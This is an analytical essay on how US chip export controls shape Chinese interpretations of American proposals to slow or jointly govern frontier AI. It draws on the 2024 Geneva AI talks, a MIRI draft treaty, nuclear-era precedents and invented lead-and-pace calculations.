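# How US chip export controls shape Chinese readings of conditional AI offers

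## The chip controls, the offers and the Chinese voices that answer them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines to China in successive rounds of export controls. Over the same period, American companies, researchers and occasionally officials have suggested that both countries slow, limit or jointly oversee frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (the "SI dialogue" from here on). A Chinese official weighing an American proposal for restraint has the chip controls in mind, and may conclude that the proposal is meant to preserve America's advantage (the "freeze reading").

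AI developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. In training, the developer feeds the model data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves, until its predictions improve. This takes a huge number of arithmetic operations. American rules of January 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the most advanced models. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip of 2023 could manage, would need about 7,900 years for a training run of that size. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. A developer with a tenth as many can wait most of a year, train a smaller model or look for a more efficient method. The supply of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run before training and how many users a company can serve afterwards.

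The compute lead is the US advantage over China in the quantity and quality of AI chips. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually measured in months. The two can change independently, because a developer short of chips may catch up through better methods or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. US firms and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission, and Beijing calls the recent accusations groundless.

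### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The US Commerce Department issues the chip controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The first set, announced on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), put certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, on the list of goods that need an export licence. It also added licence requirements for Chinese supercomputers. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any plant in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", while the Bureau would judge those for foreign-owned plants case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese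 plants make chips, wherever the equipment came from. The restrictions took effect in three steps between 7 and 21 October.

The 2022 test had counted the speed at which chips exchange data as well as their processing power, so a fast chip with slower links could escape it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), issued on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density". Sellers of certain chips just below these thresholds had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needed a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world.

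The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the third large package of controls on 2 December 2024, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that feeds it data. The Bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American exporters may supply only under special licence conditions.

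In its last week, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), of 13 January, set out what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries received an allocation, beyond which the Bureau would refuse licences. China stayed under the existing presumption of denial. For the first time, the controls also covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, were exempt.

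In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding this rule, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised a formal regulation later. Most accounts treat the rule as rescinded from that point, but a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it and that it remained legally in effect, though unenforced. This made little difference to China, because the earlier controls stood. The May 2025 announcement also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. The US later eased its controls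 on particular chips.

### What Washington said the controls were for

Three weeks before the first rules, the US national security adviser gave a reason for the controls that Chinese critics don't need to exaggerate. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology summit on 16 September that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ...". He also described the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from a Washington think tank, called this part of the speech the most explicit statement so far of the administration's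 shift on export controls and investment.

*US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the Bureau pointed to Sullivan's remarks when it discussed the new controls at a public briefing on 13 October 2022. The advisory says the Bureau described the controls as reflecting an approach of keeping as large a lead as possible.

The official documents give a narrower reason. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China used the restricted items to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and planning, and commit human rights abuses. A year later Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke of a "clear focus on military applications". Sullivan preferred the image of a small yard with a high fence, meaning tight controls on few goods. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted him that October as saying "the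 yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly."

Both reasons can be sincere. If the same chip can train a chatbot and a targeting system, an official who fears the second has grounds to withhold the chip altogether. But the controls depend mostly on how powerful the chip is and where the buyer's parent company is based, and at most loosely on the chip's intended use, so a Chinese firm with no military customers loses access too. The stated aims had also widened by December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two "primary objectives" for that month's package: slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and impairing its development of a domestic semiconductor industry. The second objective directly opposed self-reliance, China's policy of replacing foreign chips and equipment with domestic ones. A Chinese reader could therefore find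 the aim of slowing Chinese AI in the bureau's own statement, without assuming hidden motives.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account, attributes the policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would gain irreversible dominance. It adds that this worry grew among senior officials after the release of ChatGPT. That release came a month after the first rules, so the belief explains the later rounds of controls better than the first.

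### Who has offered what

A conditional offer is a proposal to limit one's own AI development, or to enter an agreement, if the other side does something in return. An example is "We will not train models above this size if you don't either." A reciprocal step is a concession that one side makes in return for a concession by the other, or to invite one. Easing the chip controls might be such a step.

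What an offer can deliver depends on who makes it. A company can slow its own training, but it cannot lift an export control or bind its competitors. Scholars and signatories of open letters can do none of these things. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace at the frontier. He also urged policymakers to keep advanced chips from China and democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible". A syndicated report on NDTV traced that phrase to the Biden administration. Trump attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, though an outsider could easily mistake Amodei's position for government policy.

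Washington does not appear ever to have made a formal offer to restrain its own frontier AI development. The public record shows none under either president, though a private one is possible. The Commerce Department announcements from 2022 to 2025 limit what China may buy but not what American developers may build at home. The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and planned more around the summit of September 2026, but agreeing to discuss risks is not an offer to slow down. Other official remarks point the opposite way. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, as Transformer reports, that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

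Beijing has faced a series of binding American rules, along with proposals of restraint from people who could not change those rules. A Chinese rejection of a company's essay is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would treat a US government offer to negotiate over American training runs or chip rules.

### Whose voice counts as Beijing's

Chinese responses come from officials, scholars and businesspeople, sometimes in the same article. *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025), published in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, collects reactions to the diffusion rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress" China and said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries of the right to progress. The commerce ministry complained of damage to trade and to companies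 worldwide, including American ones. Lü Xiang, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expected the rule to backfire on Nvidia. A data company's deputy general manager called the rule a "futile attempt" but conceded that it might slow China for a while.

Remarks by top leaders, above all Xi Jinping, are the strongest evidence of the Chinese state's position because officials below them must follow the line, but such remarks are rare and general. Foreign and commerce ministry statements come next. They commit the government and respond to particular measures, but diplomats draft them to persuade, so they establish what Beijing is prepared to say in public and only suggest what it privately expects. University scholars rank below the ministries. Some advise officials, and they often spell out reasoning that a spokesperson leaves unsaid, but they cannot commit the government. In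 a piece on NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said China would want "containment measures" such as export controls removed if Washington wanted cooperation. That is a plausible demand, but his remark does not establish that the government had made it. Company founders are less useful on state policy than on industrial facts, such as what they cannot buy, what it costs them and what they plan to build, and they too have customers and regulators to please.

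State media editorials are the weakest evidence of what leaders believe. Their writers follow a propaganda brief, sometimes for foreign readers, and the leaders do not sign the result. Beijing's newspapers would denounce an American pause proposal if leaders sincerely feared a trap, but they would probably use much the same words if leaders were quite interested and wanted better terms, or wished to rally opinion at home. The denunciation therefore barely helps to tell these cases apart. Editorials do show which message the authorities will tolerate or promote, and a sudden change of tone can be informative. Better evidence comes from actions that give up something useful, such as refusing chips that Washington has agreed to sell.

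### China's standing position

By this standard, the best single text is the Global AI Governance Initiative. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Washington had tightened the chip rules the day before, but the timing does little to prove that the initiative was a response, since a leader's forum speech takes longer than a day to prepare. China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations then sent the text to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

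The wording of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, matters for any later offer. The Initiative asserts that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It mentions neither the United States nor chips, but it clearly alludes to the US chip controls.

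But the document also supports safety rules. In it, China calls for testing based on risk level, AI that "always remains under human control", prudence by major countries in military AI, and UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* describes it as combining language close to British and American proposals on model evaluation with a defence of China's sovereignty and its own access to AI. On that reading, shared testing standards would fit easily with China's position, but a cap on development that left the chip controls in place would conflict with the clause on equal rights.

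Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, explains the history behind such suspicion. In an interview of 12 August 2026, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she divides American policy into three stages. The first Trump administration targeted particular firms and transactions, an approach typified by Huawei's placement on the Entity List. The Biden administration targeted the process by which China develops frontier AI capability. Officials looked for what limits that capability and placed controls along the chain, from chip design and fabrication to software, memory and model training. As each link came under control, she says, the "small yard" of restricted technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration also competes for the global market by pressing other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards,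 and it relies more on executive discretion and deal-making.

Cai is a scholar and does not speak for the government, but the Commerce Department's statements of December 2024 support her account of the middle stage well, though she gives less attention to the military reasons given alongside them. American documents also support her third stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended its May 2025 announcement with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance", and the White House's AI Action Plan of that summer opened by describing a race for the same goal. At a meeting in Shanghai when the Plan came out, a Chinese participant said this opening line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Transformer heard of the remark second-hand, from the American researcher Samm Sacks, and the view of one anonymous speaker can't be taken as representative of China.

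Cai thinks cooperation on advanced chips, training data and core model capability is unlikely in the near term. She sees more room for it in human control over nuclear weapons, common methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and notification of serious AI accidents, where neither side would have to open its most sensitive technology to the other.

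## When a slowdown preserves the leader's advantage and when it does not

Whether an American slowdown would keep America ahead depends on what China does in the same months. Suppose, using invented units and numbers, that both countries improve their best models by one unit of capability a month and that China is six units behind. Real progress is less steady, but at these rates China would reach today's American level in six months, and the US would still be six units ahead.

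If both sides halt, the gap stays at six units while the halt lasts. If they instead agree on a ceiling at today's American level, the US stops at once, but China continues for six months and catches up. A politician could describe either deal as a pause at the current frontier, so a Chinese negotiator would need to know whether "pause" means everyone stops where they are or nobody goes past that frontier.

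If the US alone halves its pace, China gains half a unit a month and closes the gap in twelve months. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at six units, but China takes twelve months to cover it instead of six, so the American lead doubles when measured in months.

The last case needs no agreement. The US halves its own pace and tightens the chip controls until China's pace halves too. The gap again stays at six units.

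| Invented example | US units per month | China's units per month | Gap after 12 months | China reaches today's US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 1 | 1 | 6 | after 6 months |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 6 | never |
| Ceiling at today's US level | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0 | after 6 months |
| US alone halves its pace | ½ | 1 | 0 | after 6 months |
| Both halve their pace | ½ | ½ | 6 | after 12 months |
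| US halves its pace, controls halve China's | ½ | ½ | 6 | after 12 months |

With chip controls in place, an American slowdown can therefore preserve a lead that it would otherwise erase within a year. A Chinese official who hears an offer to slow down has to ask what will happen to the controls during the slowdown. The last two rows of the table have the same numbers, but they differ politically. Either side can withdraw from an agreement. Under the controls, Washington can speed up again whenever it likes, while China has to wait for Washington to ease them or for its own factories to catch up.

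The table cannot show what motivates American officials. They might restrict chips because they fear Chinese weapons and slow their own companies because they fear accidents, without meaning to freeze anyone's position, and the gap would be the same.

### Why American advocates of slowing down want a long lead

Americans who want a slower pace usually fear that companies will lose control of their most capable systems, and they want time to make them safe first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead (as summarised by Bauschard, 2026, in *The Race to What?*).

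The same invented numbers give the size of that allowance. Suppose models become dangerous six units above today's American level, which the US would reach in six months at full speed and China in twelve. The US can then delay its arrival by up to six months before China gets there first. With a lead of twelve units instead of six, it could delay by a year. Slowing China down has a similar effect. If controls hold China to two-thirds of its pace, China needs eighteen months to reach the dangerous level, and the US can delay by a year. For a two-year delay, the controls would have to hold China to 40% of its pace.

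On these numbers, the existing lead covers only half of the shorter delay Amodei has in mind. That gives an advocate of slowing down a clear reason to ask for tighter chip controls, as Amodei did in the same essay. He also asked for crackdowns on chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV, and both would slow China further.

Nobody knows how much time safety research would need. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats the lead over a rival as a deadline, starts from the premise that extra time helps only if safety research produces protections in that time. A short delay is enough to meet a strict limit on danger if the research is productive, but the same limit can require years if it is weak, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out which is true. The paper cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting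 group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the frontier if it stopped advancing. Someone who thinks safety might take three years will want a longer lead.

A lead can also make restraint more likely, according to a model in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing slows a state down. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the value of winning, the uncertainty about who can succeed and how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. When the states are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear catastrophe, both race. A frontrunner with a comfortable lead will probably win anyway, so it may pause even while the laggard races. The preprint calls this case "Subversion". If both states fear catastrophe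 enough, both pause.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an op-ed in The New Indian Express, places Amodei's essay in the Subversion case and objects that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It adds that in the model the laggard stops when its fear of catastrophe rises, "not when its chip supply falls." That overstates the result, because Roussel and colleagues count computing power as part of the gap between the two sides, and the gap affects what each side does. But fewer chips would not make Chinese leaders more worried about losing control of AI, and in the model a mutual pause depends on both sides sharing that worry.

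A longer lead could even make a confrontation more likely. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became durable. The invented example excludes such a response, since China's only choice there is how fast to build.

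The freeze reading and the American reply both rest on the table's last row, in which each country ends the first year six units lower than it otherwise would have. An American advocate sees a slowdown the US can accept, while a Chinese official sees one that the US chose and that also sets China back without its agreement. The two sides can agree on every number and still disagree about what the lead is for and when, if ever, the US would give it up. The American argument doesn't settle the question of giving it up, because by its logic each additional month of lead allows another month of safety work.

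### A ceiling that both countries have already passed

The ceiling in the example closes the gap because it holds the leader in place and lets the follower catch up. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, have drafted a treaty with a much lower ceiling. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the US and China lead a coalition that limits the number of operations in a training run:

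- Above 10^24 operations, new training runs are illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must report a run in advance, use only approved methods and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, no approval is necessary.
- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the limit on further training is 10^23.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold that Washington chose for its own rules in January 2025, and below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, according to the draft, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Both countries would have to keep new models under the same limit, so neither could train up to today's American level, and America's larger stock of chips would no longer allow it to train bigger models than China.

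Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one cost of the draft agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That may be slightly too strong. The draft lets people keep using existing AI, so American companies would presumably keep their better models, though they could do little to improve them. But the draft gives China much that a unilateral American slowdown would not. The US and China would be the first two members of the governing council, each with a veto, and chip export controls would mainly target countries outside the agreement.

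The freeze reading fits this proposal badly, which shows that an American plan for restraint can give up the lead. But the proposal comes from people who run no government or AI company. They also concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

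### What the example leaves out

The example compares only the quality of each country's best model, not how many copies each can run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries had equally good models, the US could still run roughly nine times as many copies, as workers in the economy or, if needed, in the military. The ratio would grow if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have half a unit, a ratio of seventeen to one.

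Parrack argues from this that the US can slow its research and keep its lead, because its real advantage is in chips. He calls this pacing, which means keeping research below its maximum speed while companies continue to deploy AI. A Chinese official could accept his figures and conclude that, even if a ceiling closed the gap between models, China would remain far behind in what it could do with them. Anthropic credits the US compute lead partly to the export controls, so the official would have a reason to bring up the controls even in talks only about training.

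Better algorithms weaken any limit on training compute. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^24 a little over four years later. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Without such restrictions, a fixed compute limit would slow both countries but not stop them, and the one with the better algorithms would lead.

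The example also assumes that each country's pace is independent of the other's, but Chinese developers learn a good deal from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can distil American models, copy techniques that others have already tested and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If half of China's pace comes from such help, it will drop to three-quarters of a unit a month when the US halves its own pace, and China will take two years to close the gap instead of one. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone than many people think. That makes a slowdown more attractive to an American regulator but less useful as a signal to Beijing, because restraint is weaker evidence of America's intentions when America gives up less.

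Smuggling weakens the controls and so reduces the US lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, but only ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Chinese companies can also rent American chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres. If smuggled and rented chips restored half the pace that China had lost to the controls in the last row of the table, the gap would close in two years, and the US would lose a lead it had believed was safe when it slowed down.

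The side that is behind has more to fear from cheating. If both countries promised to halt and China secretly continued at full speed, it would need six months to catch up, and American intelligence might notice in that time. If the United States cheated, it would extend its existing lead from the first month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models secret advances under an agreement, makes the same point about the leader: "A lead buys time to respond, because a follower must first erase it". In every simulated case that left any time to respond, there was less of it two years into the agreement than at the start.

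China would therefore have strong reasons to want American data centres inspected, whatever it thought of inspections in its own. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed for a run of 10^24 operations, so a country would have to hide many more chips to cheat seriously.

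### Two refusals from the nuclear age

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a draft convention that reversed the order, banning the weapons first and requiring all stocks to be destroyed within three months. He also opposed Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. In the terms of the example, Baruch wanted the follower to halt before the leader did. The Soviet objection was reasonable, but it also suited Moscow, which already had its own bomb programme.

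China faced a similar offer in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, so the three powers could go on improving their weapons, while China had yet to test its first. In a statement on 31 July, Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", Taiwan Today reported. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, China wanted all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons, and as first steps it asked for an end to every kind of nuclear test and the removal of all foreign military bases.

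When China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, the Chinese Government (1964) issued a statement repeating its charge that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had tried to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly held by the three nuclear powers". It added that China would not have needed the bomb if the world had accepted a complete ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers were never likely to accept one, so Beijing could propose it at little risk to its own programme. But its complaint about the treaty was accurate, because a country that signed before its first test would have accepted a much heavier restriction than the three that wrote the text.

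## The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

China rejected the 1963 test ban because it would have restricted China more than the countries that wrote it. In May 2024, with US chip controls in force, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, where the Chinese side protested against American technology restrictions. That November, with the controls still in force, China joined the United States in a statement on AI and nuclear weapons that applied equally to both countries.

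### Who went to Geneva and what they wanted

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists both delegations. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which issues the chip controls. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

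American officials wanted a narrow discussion. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, one said the talks would focus on "risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems" and prepare for later rounds without seeking a major deal. Another told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies protecting American technology were "not up for negotiation". A colleague told the newspaper that the talks were also meant to help Washington promote its approach to AI safety in other countries by showing that it was engaging seriously with China.

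Beijing had left itself more room to raise other subjects. On the day of the talks, foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said the two sides would discuss AI's risks, its global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2024* (2024). The last phrase could easily cover chips.

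In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes the two sides expected different conversations. By his account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same mismatch in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and say it drew the talks into politics and trade.

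The contrast is probably real but somewhat overstated. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries. Beijing's choice of leader is more informative. Yang Tao, who co-chaired the meeting, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the ministry had not given the job to its arms control department. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its wider relationship with Washington, in which the chip controls were already a grievance.

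### Two official accounts

Both governments called the discussion constructive and said they had compared their approaches to AI risk. The White House added that the American side had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", an accusation the Chinese statement leaves out. Geopolitechs took the concerns to be about surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

The Chinese statement contains its own complaint, which the White House left out. China's foreign ministry published the statement in Chinese on WeChat, a social media platform. In Geopolitechs' full translation, China "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. The English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression on China". The tone differs,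 but in both versions the complaint is a single sentence, with no mention of chips and no request that Washington repeal any particular rule. The ministry also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, while the White House spoke of keeping lines of communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition".

The evidence that China set a condition, rather than just complaining, comes from Americans. Former Biden officials have said that Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the US unwinding its controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), a republished South China Morning Post report. Singer describes a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, and says it was rejected in 2024.

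If that is right, the conditional offer at Geneva came from Beijing, and Washington turned it down. But neither account specifies what China would have done in return, so it is hard to say how good the offer was. The former officials also have some reason to blame the failure on Chinese linkage, because their own side had ruled out bargaining over technology before the meeting began.

The link between the chip controls and the safety talks fits the freeze reading, but it does not prove that Chinese officials held that view. NDTV notes that the US had a comfortable lead in AI in May 2024. An official who suspected a plan to preserve that lead would ask about the chip controls first, but so would one who had no such suspicion and saw the talks as a good opportunity to obtain chips.

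### Why no second round followed

In late August 2024, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met in Beijing and agreed to hold more AI talks (Trivium China, 2024, *Wang and Sullivan agree to more AI talks*), but none took place under Biden. In 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the two countries had held no formal AI dialogue since Geneva (Xiao, 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, or "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety").

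Participants have said little in public about the reason. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, said in a syndicated report on NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against "every other issue they have to contend with". He said this in September 2026 and gave the war in Iran and rare earths as examples, so it is at most indirect evidence about 2024.

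Beijing was evidently willing to discuss AI while the controls stood. They were thirteen months old when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, and Washington had tightened them a month before. Early in 2024 Sullivan said that another round would follow, perhaps in the autumn, because "our controls have to evolve" as technology does (South China Morning Post, *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*). Beijing went to Geneva anyway, and in August it agreed to more talks. The controls may still have reduced its interest in setting a date for them. If Washington would not discuss chips, Chinese diplomats had little to gain from a second meeting on an American agenda.

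The choice of delegates is hard to treat as a separate cause, because a government that wants to discuss export controls will send people who can discuss them. If Beijing had sent laboratory scientists, the discussion of testing might have gone further, but the scientists could not have settled the dispute over chips. Both governments could also have changed their delegations for the next round.

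Taiwan was a more serious threat to talks of this kind. In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the US on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It announced no similar suspension of the AI talks, and six weeks later it agreed to continue them. In a meeting during Sullivan's August visit, a senior Chinese general, Zhang Youxia, accused the US of "collusion" with Taiwan, yet according to GZERO Media's *Sullivan trip sets up Biden-Xi call* the same meeting produced an agreement on more military talks. Disputes over Taiwan soured relations throughout 2024, but there is little sign that they stopped the AI dialogue.

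The American election is the explanation for the gap that best fits the dates. It was ten weeks away when Wang and Sullivan met. Sullivan said they hadn't discussed it, but both would have known that the next administration might drop anything they started. After Donald Trump won in November, Chinese officials would have been preparing a detailed exchange with people who were about to leave office. The election can't explain the whole gap, though, because Trump had been in office for sixteen months when he and Xi agreed in May 2026 to revive the dialogue. For much of that time, the two governments were fighting over tariffs and export controls.

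Unofficial contacts continued. In August 2024 Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* predicted that "serious political and institutional constraints" would limit the official dialogue and put more hope in meetings between experts. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), one such series, between Brookings and Tsinghua, lasted through periods of high tension because both countries recognised that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. The participants could speak more freely than officials because they could not commit their governments to anything.

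The chip controls are a better explanation for why the Geneva talks achieved so little than for why nobody repeated them. The governments resumed talks in 2026 with most of the controls still in place, so the controls alone cannot have made talks impossible.

### The pledge on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and shortly before the Geneva talks an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. A week after the talks, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, recommended human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds.

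The compute lead gives neither side an advantage under this pledge, because the pledge covers who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not limit how capable each country's AI can be. Suppose the US has nine times as much compute as China. Under a limit on AI development, that ratio would affect how much each country gave up and how fast it could resume if the deal collapsed. Under the nuclear pledge, both countries' leaders have to keep the decision in human hands, and extra chips help neither of them comply. Complying also does not stop China from buying chips, training larger models or closing the gap.

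The country that leads in AI arguably gives up slightly more under the pledge, since it would benefit more if machines ever made better or faster launch decisions than people. But the sacrifice is small, because neither government wants to hand that decision to machines.

The US lead in compute still matters for the military uses of AI that the pledge does not cover. Both countries can still use AI to analyse satellite images, track submarines or warn of an attack, and the results may shape what a leader decides in the few minutes available. More compute could be a real advantage in these tasks. The pledge would therefore do little to reassure a Chinese planner who worried about American AI, though the planner would lose nothing by it.

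### Xi's complaints and the December controls

Xi had objected to the technology restrictions at earlier meetings. At Woodside he told Biden that holding back China's technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. In an April 2024 phone call, he warned that China would not "sit back and watch" if the US insisted on containing Chinese high-tech industries. In the article that The Korea Times republished, Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist in Chinese technology, said that Xi raised export controls "regularly" in his talks with Biden. Xi had other things to ask for in those talks, so his repeated objections suggest that the restrictions mattered to him.

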